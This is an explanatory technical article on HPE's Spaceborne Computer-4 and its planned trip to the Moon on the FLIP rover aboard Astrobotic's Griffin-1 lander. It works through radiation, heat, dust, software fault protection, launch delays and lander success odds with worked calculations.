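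The lack of a crew on the Moon matters less than it might seem, because HPE designed the first computer to work without maintenance once astronauts had installed it. The Register does mention a quick replacement during one of the power shutdowns, apparently of the failed power supply. The second computer benefited more from human help, since astronauts could open it and HPE could bring half of it back to Earth for an upgrade. On the Moon, HPE will be able to change the software but none of the parts.

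Radiation is harder to compare. Earth's magnetic field deflects many of the charged particles heading for the station, and the hull stops some of the rest. In 2019, Goh, who already hoped to send a computer to the Moon, called the station's orbit "somewhat protected". The Moon has no global magnetic field, so more particles from solar storms and deep space reach its surface. But it lies far outside Earth's radiation belts, and a rover there won't cross the South Atlantic Anomaly several times a day. The first computer's 6,879 crossings show that ordinary servers can tolerate repeated doses of radiation, but not how they would perform in a large solar storm without Earth's protection.

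SBC-4 will also have much less spare hardware. The first computer kept working after losing nine drives because it had 11 others, and the second had four servers and more than 130 terabytes of storage. SBC-4 is a new design with one terabyte of storage, and a single failed part on the Moon could end the experiment.

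## The computer and how it is protected

HPE could adapt servers it already sold for use on the space station. FLIP has no room for anything that large, so HPE had to design a new computer, Norm Follett said in *What is Spaceborne Lunar?*, a late-2025 episode of the company's podcast. SBC-4 is a flat metal blade about 10 inches long and 4 inches wide (25 by 10 cm). It contains a CPU, a small GPU and one terabyte of storage, and it connects to the rover by ordinary Ethernet. It has no battery and draws all its power from FLIP's solar panel and batteries. Follett says the computer will sit inside the rover's body.

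SBC-4 weighs 1.2 kg and has an aluminium case, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *HPE szuperszámítógép indul a Holdra 2026-ban* (2026), a short Hungarian news item that does not name its source. The mass is plausible for a metal case of that size. ServeTheHome's *This is the Storage of Spaceborne Computer 4*, based on a close look at the module at HPE's conference, describes it as a little lighter than expected. At 1.2 kg, SBC-4 would weigh about one forty-fourth as much as the first station computer.

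### What is inside

HPE has not disclosed the make or model of the CPU and GPU, the amount of memory, the power draw, or the size of the radiator. HardverFokusz.hu adds only that the CPU is 64-bit, as is nearly every current processor that could run a language model. Leong calls the GPU "bespoke", and Follett told Bird and Jarrell that the case holds two circuit cards, which HPE separated and rewired to spread the heat. Both descriptions would fit a standard GPU on a modified card, so "bespoke" need not mean a custom chip.

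The missing memory and power figures matter because memory limits the size of the language model that the computer can run, and power draw determines how much heat it must get rid of. Small boards with a CPU and GPU, like those used in robots, typically draw 10 to 60 watts, and SBC-4 probably falls in that range.

ServeTheHome identifies the storage drive as a Kioxia BG-series M.2 card, a tiny model also found in cheap mini PCs. HPE chose flash for its space station computers too. According to Digitalisation World's *SSDs sent into space*, flash drives have no moving parts, and they are faster and less sensitive to electromagnetic waves than hard disks. Flash is also better suited to a vacuum, because the heads of an ordinary hard disk float on a cushion of air.

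The BG series also has no DRAM, the separate memory chip where larger drives keep an index of their contents. Leaving it out saves weight and removes one part that could fail, but makes the drive somewhat slower. Kioxia sent several drives to the engineers who tested and integrated the hardware, and the BG drives passed, according to ServeTheHome. Evidence from the station is less direct, because the refurbished computer that Fernandez describes uses three other Kioxia series.

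Small consumer drives also usually lack the capacitors that let a data-centre drive finish writing when the power fails. A drive without them can't have the capacitor fault that Kioxia blames for the failures in the first station computer, but it is more likely to lose the last data it received before a power cut.

Sources disagree on whether SBC-4 has more than one drive. ServeTheHome describes one, while Fišer and HardverFokusz.hu mention "drives". This matters because a computer with only one drive can't keep a second copy of its data on another.

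### How radiation wears out a chip

A chip is made of transistors, which act as tiny switches. In a typical transistor, a thin layer of insulator separates the electrode that controls the switch from the silicon that carries the current. A charged particle passing through the insulator knocks electrons loose. The electrons soon drift away, but some of the positive charge they leave behind stays trapped.

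Over months or years, this trapped charge builds up and shifts the voltage at which the transistor switches. Some transistors never turn off completely, which wastes power and heats the chip, and others switch too slowly. Eventually the chip stops working. Engineers call the energy a chip absorbs over its life the total ionising dose, and measure it in grays (one joule per kilogram) or rads (100 to the gray).

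The first measurement of this dose on the lunar surface came from a German-built instrument on Chang'e-4, a Chinese lander that reached the far side of the Moon in January 2019. Shenyi Zhang, Robert Wimmer-Schweingruber and colleagues reported in 2020 that silicon there absorbed an average of 13.2 micrograys an hour. Over a year, that gives

13.2 µGy/h × 8,760 h ≈ 0.116 Gy ≈ 12 rads.

Ordinary commercial chips typically tolerate a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of rads. A chip that failed at 5,000 rads would last more than 400 years at the dose rate Chang'e-4 measured. Gradual wear from background radiation is therefore a minor threat to a one-year mission, even if the dose inside FLIP is several times higher.

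The case would do little to reduce the background dose. Three millimetres of aluminium stop protons with energies up to about 25 million electronvolts, but a typical cosmic ray has around a billion electronvolts. The Moon blocks cosmic rays from below the horizon, but those that hit the soil knock neutrons out of it. Neutrons and gamma rays accounted for nearly a quarter of the dose that Chang'e-4 measured.

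The Sun was quiet during those measurements, and a quiet Sun lets more cosmic rays into the inner solar system. SBC-4 should arrive a few years after the Sun's most active period, so the background radiation may be somewhat lower, but large solar storms are more likely.

### What a solar storm would add

In a large solar storm, the Sun can emit protons at thousands of times the normal rate for several days. Most have much less energy than cosmic rays, so shielding works better against them. A storm like the largest of the past sixty years could still deliver roughly 5 grays, or 500 rads, to a chip on the Moon behind a few millimetres of aluminium. That is about as much as the chip would receive from background radiation in 40 years, but only a tenth of the dose the 5,000-rad chip can withstand.

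The bigger danger is the number of sudden errors during the storm. The station computer had few errors in the May 2024 storm, but it also had better protection. On the Moon, HPE may do better to switch the computer off until the storm passes. A chip without power still absorbs radiation, but particles can't interrupt its calculations or set off a destructive surge of current. The protons usually arrive at least tens of minutes after the flare that produces them, so operators may have time to switch the computer off if they have radio contact with the rover.

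### How one particle causes an error

A single-event effect is an error or failure caused by one particle. The particle leaves a trail of loose electrons through the silicon, and electric fields inside the chip sweep some of them into a nearby transistor. If enough charge arrives at once, a stored 1 becomes a 0, or the reverse.

An iron nucleus can flip a memory bit directly, whereas a fast proton usually has to hit a silicon nucleus and send heavier fragments through the chip. A modern memory cell may flip when it collects a few thousand electrons. A fast proton frees about 120 electrons for every micrometre of silicon it crosses. An iron nucleus at a similar speed has 26 times the electric charge, and the number of freed electrons grows with the square of the charge, so it frees about 26² = 676 times as many, or about 80,000 per micrometre.

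A flipped bit does no lasting damage, and writing the correct value back repairs it. The error may change the colour of one pixel in a picture or crash a program. A particle can also upset the circuits that control a chip, freezing the whole chip until someone restarts it.

Latch-up is more dangerous. Many chips contain unintended paths between the power supply and ground, which normally carry no current. A particle can switch on such a path, and the resulting current keeps it on until the power is shut off. If the power stays on, the chip may burn out. In transistors that handle higher voltages, such as those in power converters, a single particle can cause permanent damage almost at once.

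### What "nearly three times" means

Cosmic radiation at the landing site is nearly three times as intense as inside the space station, according to *Astrolab's FLIP rover to run first large language models on the moon*. This is similar to the result from the Chang'e-4 team, who found that the dose equivalent from cosmic rays was about 2.6 times as high on the Moon as on the station. Dose equivalent gives extra weight to particles that do more harm to living tissue, so it does not directly describe radiation's effect on a chip.

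Even an exact ratio for silicon would not tell HPE how many more failures to expect. Dose adds up the energy from all particles, and 676 fast protons deposit as much as one iron nucleus, though only the iron nucleus is likely to flip a bit directly. Engineers instead estimate an error rate by multiplying the number of particles of each kind by the chip's sensitivity to that kind and adding the results:

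R = Φ₁σ₁ + Φ₂σ₂ + …

Here Φ is the number of particles that cross each square centimetre in a day, and σ is the sensitive area the chip presents to them. Engineers measure σ by firing particle beams at the chip. HPE has not published such measurements for SBC-4, and nobody outside the project can look them up without the chip's name.

Suppose that the rate of single-event effects really did triple. The consequences would depend on the fault:

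- **Single flipped bits.** Memory with error correction repairs each one, so three times as many would hardly matter.
- **Two flips in the same block of memory.** The usual error correction can detect these but not repair them. Both have to happen before the computer repairs the first, so their rate grows with the square of the flip rate and would be nine times as high.
- **Destructive latch-up.** If the station's conditions would cause one case every ten years on average, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%. At three times the rate it is 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26%.

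These rates are invented to show the arithmetic. They also show why error-correcting memory would be valuable. HPE has not said whether SBC-4 has it.

### Heat

Heat may limit SBC-4's day-to-day work more than radiation does. A desktop computer blows its heat into the surrounding air. The Moon has no air, so SBC-4 can lose heat only by conducting it through solid parts that touch or by radiating it, mostly as infrared light.

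SBC-4's case also serves as its cooling system. Follett told Bird and Jarrell that the chips warm the case, the case warms a radiator plate on the rover, and the plate radiates the heat away. The radiator is a separate part and was missing from the module that ServeTheHome photographed.

A strip of common aluminium alloy 10 cm wide and 3 mm thick, carrying 17 watts of heat over 10 cm, would be about 34 °C hotter at one end than at the other. A loose joint would increase the difference, because in a vacuum the gaps contain no air to help carry heat across. HPE can reduce the difference with a shorter path or thicker metal, but thicker metal adds weight.

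For the last step, the heat that the radiator gets rid of is

P = εσA(T⁴ − T_env⁴).

P is the power in watts, A the radiator's area in square metres, T its temperature in kelvins and T_env the temperature of whatever it faces. The factor ε describes how well the surface radiates, from 0 to 1, and σ is now a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²K⁴. An area of 0.03 m² is only slightly larger than one face of SBC-4. At 330 K (57 °C), with ε = 0.85 and nothing but cold space in view, it sheds

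0.85 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 0.03 × 330⁴ ≈ 17 W.

That is about the power of two LED light bulbs. The heat a radiator sheds rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so a slightly hotter radiator sheds much more. But to shed 34 watts, the same plate would have to reach 119 °C, which is too hot for most commercial chips and drives, so a computer that draws that much needs a larger radiator.

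The heat a plate sheds also depends on its surface. The module at HPE's conference was gold-coloured, and bare shiny metal has an emissivity (ε) of around 0.05. A plate with that finish would shed only 1 watt, which is one good reason to pass the heat to a separate radiator with a higher emissivity.

Temperatures near the landing site range from 80 °C in sunlight to −200 °C in shadow, according to *Astrolab's FLIP rover to run first large language models on the moon*. These must be ground temperatures, since there is no air to measure. The next table shows how they would affect the same 0.03 m² radiator at 57 °C, leaving out direct sunlight.

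| What the radiator faces | Heat it sheds |
|---|---|
| Cold space only | 17 W |
| Ground in shadow at −200 °C | 17 W |
| Half space, half sunlit ground at 80 °C | 6 W |
| Sunlit ground at 80 °C only | −5 W (it gains heat) |

The best place for a radiator near the pole is on top of the rover, facing the sky, because the Sun stays close to the horizon and little direct light falls on a horizontal surface. The rover's tilt on a slope would change this somewhat.

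SBC-4 could also work in bursts. If no heat escaped, 17 watts would warm 1.2 kg of aluminium by about 1 °C a minute, so the computer could run for roughly an hour as it warmed from 20 °C to 80 °C, then stop to cool. That would suit the batch jobs Follett expects, but not a program that must monitor its surroundings continuously.

In shadow, the computer has to be kept warm instead. A radiator can't easily be turned off, and at −23 °C the one in the table would still lose nearly 6 watts. To stay at that temperature, an idle computer would need at least that much heat from a heater, or some way to break its thermal connection with the plate. Makers of consumer flash drives often allow storage only down to about −40 °C. Repeated cooling and warming also strains the joints between chips and boards, because the materials shrink by different amounts. Whether SBC-4 survives a long cold spell will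 depend mostly on the rover.

### Launch and dust

SBC-4 also has to survive launch, when vibration can crack solder joints, loosen connectors and flex circuit boards. NASA's general standard for testing light components calls for random shaking with an average strength of about 14 times Earth's gravity and peaks roughly three times as strong. At those peaks, the mountings of a 1.2 kg module would have to withstand a force equal to the weight of 50 kg. A short, light drive also helps, because a small card bends less than a large one.

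Scott Wiest, a chief technology officer at HPE, said in *HPE is taking AI to the moon* that the company freezes its ordinary hardware, shakes it and puts it in ovens. He was describing HPE's testing in general. The article also mentions that HPE and Kioxia tested data storage under lunar conditions, but it doesn't give temperatures, radiation doses or numbers of failures.

Lunar dust is sharp, and it clings to surfaces because it carries an electric charge. A fan would spread it through the case, but SBC-4 has none. Dust on the radiator is a more serious risk. A clean white radiator absorbs perhaps 15% of the sunlight that hits it, while lunar soil absorbs nearly 90%. In full sunlight, a clean 0.03 m² plate would absorb about 6 watts. If dust covered half of it, the plate would absorb about 21 watts, more than the 17 watts it can shed. Lunokhod 2 failed because soil got on its radiator. A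 horizontal plate at the pole would absorb much less sunlight, but it would also collect any dust the wheels throw up.

### Protection by software

Most of HPE's experience is in software hardening, which uses programs to detect faults in ordinary hardware and limit the damage. TechRadar's *HPE and NASA team up to take PCs into space* explains that the first Spaceborne Computer took this approach "without requiring additional hardware". This is true of special chips and shielding, but the computer carried many spare parts, and the software could not have protected the data without the extra drives.

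HPE has not described SBC-4's protective software in detail. Follett told Bird and Jarrell that the company had tested its software on the station to prepare for journeys farther into space, so SBC-4 will probably use many of the same methods.

The first step is **monitoring**. The software regularly reads the computer's temperatures, voltages and currents, and counts the errors that the memory and drives have corrected. It then needs limits that define which readings are dangerous. Fernandez lists finding those limits as one aim of the first mission. SBC-4 will need new ones for its different chip and for conditions on the Moon.

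**Slowing down** is the mildest response. A chip's power use is roughly proportional to its clock speed multiplied by the square of its voltage. Reducing both by 20% cuts power to 0.8³, or about half, while the computer still does 80% of the work. This is very useful when the radiator is warm or the rover's batteries are low. Slowing down does little against flipped bits, as HPE found on the station, and a lower voltage can make them more likely because each memory cell holds less charge.

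**Safe shutdown** follows if conditions get worse. The software stops accepting jobs, saves its data and turns off the power. In a solar storm, HPE could do this early. Cutting the power is the only remedy for latch-up, and it has to happen quickly. That usually takes a separate circuit to monitor the current, because a program on the affected chip may already have stopped.

**Mirrored drives** hold the same data twice, so one can fail without data loss. If each drive had a 10% chance of failing during the mission, and the failures were independent, the chance of losing both would be 1%. The failures would not be independent if both drives came from the same bad batch, as may have been the case in the first station computer. If SBC-4 has a single drive, its software can store two copies of a file in different places on it, which protects the file if part of the drive is damaged but not if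 the whole drive fails.

**Checksums** reveal damaged data. The software calculates a short number from a file and stores the number. Later it repeats the calculation, and if the result differs, the file or the stored number has changed. A 32-bit checksum misses random damage only about once in 4.3 billion cases. A checksum can't restore the file, so the software needs a good copy from elsewhere. If there is none on the rover, HPE has to send a repair from Earth, but may not have to send the whole file. In a station experiment that Fernandez describes, sending a 50-kilobyte patch instead of a new copy of a 5-gigabyte software package cut the upload time from more than six hours to about two seconds.

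**Restarting** clears most temporary faults. A program can save its progress at intervals, creating checkpoints, so that it doesn't have to start over after each restart. More frequent saves take more time but reduce the work repeated after a fault. A common rule for the best interval is √(2 × the time to save × the average time between faults). If saving takes 10 seconds and a fault occurs once a day, the program should save about every 22 minutes, and each fault will lose about 11 minutes of work on average. If the computer freezes, something outside it has to force the restart, usually a timer that cuts the power when the computer stops sending it a regular signal. FLIP could also do this, since it supplies the power.

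If a bit flips inside the processor during a calculation, the computer may keep running and save a wrong answer with a valid checksum. Running the calculation twice will usually expose the error, but it takes twice the time and energy. HPE could also compare results with an identical computer on the ground, as it did with the first station computer. This works for a benchmark, which has the same input in both places, but it is less practical for new lidar data, which would first have to be sent to Earth.

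Software can't repair a burnt-out chip, a cracked solder joint or a failed power converter. It also can't undo wear from radiation or cool a computer whose radiator is covered in dust. A module this small may have no spare parts for the software to switch to. The protective software needs a working processor to run on and an intact copy of itself to load after a restart.

### The alternative: radiation-hardened processors

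The traditional solution is to build a chip that resists radiation. Manufacturers can put the transistors on an insulating layer, which blocks the paths that cause latch-up. They can also use larger memory cells that need more charge to flip, and build critical circuits three times so that two correct copies outvote a faulty one. These measures take up space on the chip, and the design and testing take years. Because few customers buy such chips, the price of each one includes a large share of the cost.

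On HPE's Technology Now, Follett says NASA used to spend "tremendous amounts of money" and time on building its own computers. HPE has an interest in this claim because it sells the alternative, but the price difference is real. The table compares typical figures for the RAD750, the radiation-hardened processor in NASA's Curiosity and Perseverance rovers, and an ordinary low-power board that SBC-4 might contain.

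| | RAD750 | Ordinary low-power CPU and GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $200,000 or more per board | Hundreds to a few thousand dollars |
| Clock speed | Up to 200 MHz | 1,000 to 2,500 MHz, with several cores |
| Dose it tolerates | 200,000 to 1,000,000 rads | A few thousand to tens of thousands of rads |
| Latch-up | Immune | Depends on the chip |

The advantage in dose tolerance is irrelevant for SBC-4, which should absorb about 12 rads a year outside solar storms. Immunity to latch-up is much more valuable, because without it a single particle could end the mission.

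The lower price of ordinary chips also matters less when transport is so expensive. Astrobotic has advertised delivery to the lunar surface on its smaller lander, Peregrine, for about $1.2 million per kilogram. At that rate, transporting SBC-4 would cost over $1.4 million, several times the price of a hardened board.

The strongest reason to use an ordinary board instead of a radiation-hardened one is speed. An ordinary board with several faster cores and a GPU can run AI models thousands of times as fast as a RAD750, a hardened processor that is far too slow for a useful language model. Even if SBC-4 lost half its time to restarts and repeated calculations, it would still get far more done. The gap should shrink, since in 2022 NASA commissioned a new hardened processor from the chipmaker Microchip that is meant to have at least 100 times the computing capacity of current ones.

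A spacecraft can also combine the two approaches. NASA's small Mars helicopter, Ingenuity, used an ordinary phone processor for navigation, with tougher chips to control the flight and restart the processor if necessary. NASA planned up to five flights, and Ingenuity made 72. HPE's computers on the station likewise did not control it, and Follett describes SBC-4 as a scientific platform too. If FLIP can drive, communicate and keep itself warm without SBC-4, HPE would lose some results if the computer crashed, but the rover would not be in danger.

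## How the computer is to reach the Moon and work there

SBC-4 will travel aboard the FLIP rover, which the Griffin-1 lander will carry to the Moon after launching on a Falcon Heavy. The landing is the riskiest step. Only one of the four landers that have flown under NASA's CLPS program landed upright and completed its mission.

### How FLIP replaced VIPER

Astrobotic developed Griffin-1 to carry a different rover, VIPER, which was to drill for ice near the Moon's south pole. NASA hired the company in June 2020 to deliver VIPER for $199.5 million. By July 2022 the price had reached $320.4 million, mainly because NASA wanted more ground tests of the lander, according to Spaceflight Now's *Astrobotic delays Griffin-1 Moon mission to NET July 2026*. Two years later NASA stopped work on VIPER, saying its rising cost threatened other CLPS missions. Astrobotic (2025) lists delays to the lander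 among NASA's reasons. NASA kept the delivery contract to test a large lander, which could carry another payload or a dead weight.

In February 2025 Astrobotic announced that Astrolab's FLIP rover would take VIPER's place. Astrolab's Jaret Matthews had told SpaceNews in October 2024 that the company had been working on FLIP for only about six weeks. It was converting a ground test unit for its larger FLEX rover into a vehicle that could fly. FLIP is about the same size as VIPER, but none of its four NASA instruments can drill for ice. NASA later revived VIPER and moved it to Blue Origin's Blue Moon Mark 1 lander, according to SpaceNews' *Astrobotic unveils Griffin-1 lunar lander*.

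### The launch date

Griffin-1 is already about three years late.

| Date of the statement | Launch target | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Late 2023 | NASA orders the delivery of VIPER |
| July 2022 | November 2024 | NASA asks for more tests of the lander |
| July 2024 | Fall 2025 at the earliest | NASA drops VIPER |
| February 2025 | End of 2025 | FLIP joins the flight |
| October 2025 | July 2026 | Astrobotic has yet to install the propellant tanks |
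| May 2026 | Late 2026 | FLIP is about to start its final tests |
| October 14, 2026 | January 2027 at the earliest | A NASA official's slides |
| November 2, 2026 | Late 2026 | Voyager's quarterly results |

The last two rows conflict. The slides belonged to Ryan Stephan, who runs the cargo landers office of NASA's Moon Base program. *Dodging bullets and firing blanks* (Foust, 2026) quotes him telling his audience that the launch would come at the "end of this year, beginning of next year". Almost three weeks later, Voyager, which bought Astrobotic in July 2026, repeated the earlier target to its investors, according to the Japanese news report *月着陸船「グリフィン1」、打ち上げは2027年1月以降に延期か* (sorae, 2026). HPE's October 20 announcement also gave late 2026.

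Griffin-1 looks more likely to launch in January 2027 or later. On November 16, Jspace News' *Griffin-1 and the Moon landers lined up to launch next* (2026) still gave late 2026 as the target, but the lander had yet to travel from Pittsburgh to Cape Canaveral, where technicians have to mount the FLIP rover on it, load propellant and attach it to the rocket. Firefly's Blue Ghost 1, a smaller lander with no large rover to install, reached Florida about a month before its launch in January 2025.

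The earlier delays support the same conclusion. In the 76 months from June 2020 to October 2026, the target launch date slipped by about 38 months, or half a month per month. At that rate, a launch scheduled for six weeks from now would happen in twelve. This rule is crude, and delays should shrink once the hardware is finished, but it would put the launch in February 2027.

Griffin-1 may still fly before its competitors. NASA renamed the flight "Moon Base 2" in May 2026, which is why ITPro's report uses that numeral. Blue Origin's lander was to be Moon Base 1, but a New Glenn rocket exploded on its launch pad two days after the renaming. The launches of Blue Origin's lander and the other two CLPS landers NASA had hoped would fly in 2026 have all slipped into 2027.

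### Launch and the trip to the Moon

The Falcon Heavy will lift off from pad 39A at NASA's Kennedy Space Center. The rocket is probably the most dependable part of the plan. It succeeded on all 11 of its flights from 2018 to 2024, and its three boosters are closely related to the Falcon 9, which has flown hundreds of times.

Griffin-1 has never flown, so Voyager had to test it on the ground. The tests took nearly three months at JPL in California, according to NASA (2026), and ended by mid-October. Jspace News describes the sequence:

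- **Balance.** On July 20, engineers spun the lander on a table to measure its mass and how that mass is distributed. The guidance software needs these figures to steer.
- **Electrical interference.** In a foam-lined chamber, they checked that the lander's electronics do not disturb one another.
- **Noise.** On August 12 they exposed it to sound of up to 153 decibels, to imitate the launch. That is about 200 times the power of a sound at the threshold of pain, around 130 decibels.
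- **Vibration.** They shook the lander in three directions.
- **Heat, cold and vacuum.** For about two weeks they alternately heated and cooled it in a vacuum chamber, between 75 °C and −100 °C.

NASA JPL notes that the same laboratory tested Blue Ghost 1 before its successful landing. Griffin-1's tests show that it can probably survive the launch and the flight, but they did not include a landing or FLIP, which will be added to the lander later, in Florida.

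After the rocket releases it, Griffin-1 must contact Earth through NASA's Deep Space Network, whose antennas are in California, Spain and Australia. Engineers tested that link on the ground in 2024, according to Astrobotic's *Griffin Mission One Ground Testing with NASA’s Deep Space Network a Success* (2024). The trip will take 10.5 to 25.5 days, depending on the launch date, according to the Pittsburgh Technology Council's *Astrobotic’s Griffin Lander Takes Its Next Giant Leap Toward the Moon*.

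The lander must also keep its propellant. Griffin-1 weighs 1,265 kg, which must be its mass when empty, and its cargo adds about 500 kg. (Jspace News gives the cargo as "more than 1,100 pounds (455 kg)", but 1,100 pounds is 499 kg.) Entering lunar orbit and landing together require a change in speed of about 2.8 km per second. If the exhaust leaves the engines at 3.1 km per second, a typical value, the rocket equation gives the ratio of the mass before braking to the mass after it:

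e^(2.8/3.1) ≈ 2.5.

To land about 1,770 kg, Griffin-1 would therefore have to start with about 4,400 kg, of which some 2,600 kg is propellant.

Astrobotic's first lander, Peregrine, launched on January 8, 2024, but could not land on the Moon because it lost propellant. Within hours of launch, a valve that controlled the flow of helium failed to close properly. Helium rushed into a tank of oxidiser, the chemical that burns the fuel, and the tank burst. Ten days later, Astrobotic steered Peregrine into the Earth's atmosphere, where it burned up. A review board concluded that vibration had probably loosened parts inside the valve.

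Griffin-1 has two valves of different designs, and both would have to fail to cause the same accident. "We are done with valve issues on our landers," said Astrobotic's founder, John Thornton, according to Spaceflight Now's *Astrobotic showcases Griffin-1 lander ahead of environmental testing in California* (2026). If each valve had a 2% chance of sticking open, and the failures were independent, the chance of both sticking open would be 0.04%. But if the valves are in series, as his description implies, either one could block the flow by sticking shut, so the second valve makes that fault more likely.

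Peregrine's electronics worked for the whole ten days, and Thornton says the valve was the only problem Astrobotic found that would have prevented a landing attempt. But Griffin-1 is much larger, and he admits that scaling up the design was harder than the company expected.

### Nobile Crater or Mons Mouton?

Jspace News says that Griffin-1 will land in Nobile Crater, while ServerNews and other coverage of HPE's announcement name Mons Mouton as the site. Mons Mouton is a broad, flat-topped mountain that adjoins the crater's western rim, about 5 degrees from the south pole. The mountain had no official name when NASA chose the area west of Nobile for VIPER in 2021. It was named in 2023 after the NASA mathematician Melba Mouton.

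Astrobotic's 2025 announcement uses the looser phrase "Nobile Region", which covers both Mons Mouton and the crater beside it. Griffin-1 will probably land on or near Mons Mouton. The crater floor would be a poor place for a solar-powered rover, because much of it gets little or no sunlight.

### The descent

Griffin-1 will have to land without help from Earth, because the signal delay leaves operators no time to correct a mistake. In low lunar orbit it will be moving at about 1.7 km per second, and it will have to lose nearly all of that speed within minutes.

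SpaceNews describes three systems that will guide the lander. First, a computer compares camera pictures with a stored map to work out the lander's position. A few kilometres up, a Doppler lidar starts to measure the lander's speed. Its light returns from the surface at a slightly different frequency when the lander is moving towards or away from the ground. At a typical infrared wavelength of 1.55 micrometres, a speed of 1 metre per second shifts the frequency by 1.3 million cycles per second, which electronics can measure easily. Just above the surface, a second lidar scans for obstacles as small as 15 cm, and the computer steers to a clear spot.

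The second lidar supplies its own light, which is particularly valuable near the pole, where the Sun is always low. When the Sun is 5 degrees above the horizon, a 15 cm rock casts a shadow 1.7 metres long, and in a camera image it can be hard to tell shadows from holes. NASA's maps are of limited help at this scale. Carlos García-Galán, who manages the Moon Base program, told SpaceNews that NASA knows these areas to within metres but needs to know them to within centimetres.

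Astrobotic has tested the sensors on helicopters, aircraft and small rockets, and has run thousands of simulated landings. In the most complete simulations, software called LunaRay generates the images and lidar data that the sensors would record, and the landing software responds to them as it would in flight, according to Astrobotic's *Griffin-1 Mission Update*. Other tests check that the sensors' clocks agree, Space Daily reports. At orbital speed, a clock error of a tenth of a second would shift the lander's estimated position by 170 metres. No test on Earth can reproduce the whole descent, because Earth's gravity is six times as strong as the Moon's and its air affects the exhaust and the vehicle.

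### Driving off

On the Moon, FLIP's 480 kg will weigh as much as 79 kg does on Earth. Its airless tyres deform under load, which spreads its weight over soft soil. The tyres and battery modules are the same as those of FLEX. The solar array stands upright because sunlight near the pole arrives almost horizontally. Astrolab's *FLIP* gives the rover's range as more than 10 km and its payload capacity as up to 30 kg. Divided among 20 payloads, that capacity is 1.5 kg each, so the reported 1.2 kg for SBC-4 is about average.

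Astrolab (2026) says that the FLIP rover can leave the top of the lander without a ramp, but Astrobotic mentioned fitting ramps to Griffin-1 in its October 2025 update. Both can be true, since Astrobotic designed the lander for VIPER, which needed ramps, and FLIP could still use them. Astrolab has practised the descent with a test version of FLIP.

All this assumes that the lander is upright. Intuitive Machines' IM-2 lander fell over in March 2025, and the small rover it was carrying, MAPP, never got out.

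Griffin-1 could succeed by Voyager's definition before SBC-4 had run a single program, which would not be enough for HPE. Voyager Technologies' *Meet Voyager’s Lunar Missions* (2026) lists the objectives as a soft landing and at least five Earth days of work on the surface, including delivery of the rovers. García-Galán similarly considers the payload on the first few landings "less relevant than the act of getting there and trying things".

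### Switching on the computer

HPE has not published a start-up procedure, but much of the order follows from the computer's dependence on the rover. FLIP first has to point its solar array at the Sun, charge its batteries and establish a radio link. Its operators then have to check that SBC-4 is neither too hot nor too cold before they turn it on. The computer's first useful message would be a report on its temperatures, voltages and storage, which HPE would want to see before starting any demanding work.

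Astrolab might switch the computer on while FLIP is still on top of the lander. Even a short benchmark there would count as computing on the Moon, so HPE would have achieved that even if the rover then failed during the drive down. But the lander might restrict the rover's view of the sky or the Sun, and so limit cooling or power.

The computer has probably already been through the rover's launch tests. HPE reported its installation in February 2026. In May, Foust described FLIP as effectively complete, with shock, vibration and vacuum tests still to come, and by mid-June Spaceflight Now reported that those tests had begun after Astrolab installed the payloads. Gohd (2026), in *A supercomputer is about to launch to the moon*, described the rover as ready to launch on October 20. Astrolab's website calls the rover "flight qualified" but gives no test results.

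FLIP will also carry an instrument from NASA's Johnson Space Center to measure how much dust settles on surfaces and how much it degrades radiators and solar panels. Astrolab will also test protective coatings on FLIP's own radiator and solar array. If SBC-4 gradually ran hotter, these measurements could show whether dust was the cause. SBC-4 is also to process lidar data, probably from the instrument that NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center is sending on FLIP to make three-dimensional maps.

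### Lunar night

HPE expects the mission to last a year, but Astrolab's published goal is more modest. FLIP is to drive several kilometres, reach a place to hibernate and survive at least one lunar night, according to the Pittsburgh Technology Council.

Over most of the Moon, night lasts nearly 15 Earth days. Near the pole, the Sun circles just above or below the horizon, so the length of the night depends on the season and the terrain. High ground may be dark for only a few days at a time, while a nearby hollow stays dark for weeks. How long FLIP stays in the dark therefore depends heavily on where it hibernates.

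If the dormant rover needed 50 watts to keep its batteries and electronics warm, it would use 17.7 kilowatt-hours over a full 14.8-day night, but only 4.8 over a four-day night. At 200 watt-hours per kilogram, the batteries for the long night would weigh about 89 kg, nearly a fifth of the rover's mass, compared with 24 kg for the short one. Astrolab has not published the actual figures, but high ground would give any solar-powered rover a similar advantage.

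To hibernate, a rover parks with its solar array facing the point where the Sun will return and switches off almost everything except heaters and a timer. SBC-4 will be off too. When sunlight reaches the array, the batteries have to warm up before they can safely charge. The rover has to wait for this before it can restart its radio and, eventually, the computer.

None of the American commercial landers has survived a lunar night. The Soviet Lunokhods and China's rovers used heat from radioactive material to stay warm. Japan's SLIM lander had no such heat source and was not designed to survive even one night, but it restarted after three in 2024, so ordinary electronics can sometimes endure the cold.

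A year contains about 12 lunar nights. If FLIP had a 90% chance of surviving each one, its chance of surviving all 12 would be 0.9¹² ≈ 28%. Some polar nights may be short enough for it to keep operating, which would improve the odds. HPE should still run its most important tests before the first night.

### What the record says about Griffin-1's chances

Four CLPS missions have flown.

| Mission | Company | Launch | Destination | Result |
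|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peregrine | Astrobotic | January 8, 2024 | Near the Gruithuisen Domes, far from the poles | Lost propellant and never attempted to land |
| IM-1 | Intuitive Machines | February 15, 2024 | Malapert A, near the south pole | Landed and tipped over, worked for about a week |
| Blue Ghost 1 | Firefly Aerospace | January 15, 2025 | Mare Crisium, a plain far from the poles | Landed upright and completed its mission |
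| IM-2 | Intuitive Machines | February 26, 2025 | Mons Mouton | Ended up on its side in a crater, worked for less than a day |

One full success in four suggests a success rate of 25%, but so small a sample leaves room for almost anything. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing no more than one success in four would be

(1 − p)⁴ + 4p(1 − p)³.

The chance of at most one success in four attempts falls to 2.5% when p is about 81%. The chance of at least one success, 1 − (1 − p)⁴, falls to 2.5% when p is about 0.6%. The usual 95% confidence interval for p therefore runs from 0.6% to 81%. The record is hard to reconcile with a 90% success rate for these landers, but it doesn't narrow the range much further.

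Three private landers from outside the program all crashed: Israel's Beresheet in 2019 and two from the Japanese company ispace in 2023 and 2025. Including them makes the record one success in seven, and the interval then runs from 0.4% to 58%. Both calculations treat the missions as repeated trials of one machine, although they involved different companies and designs.

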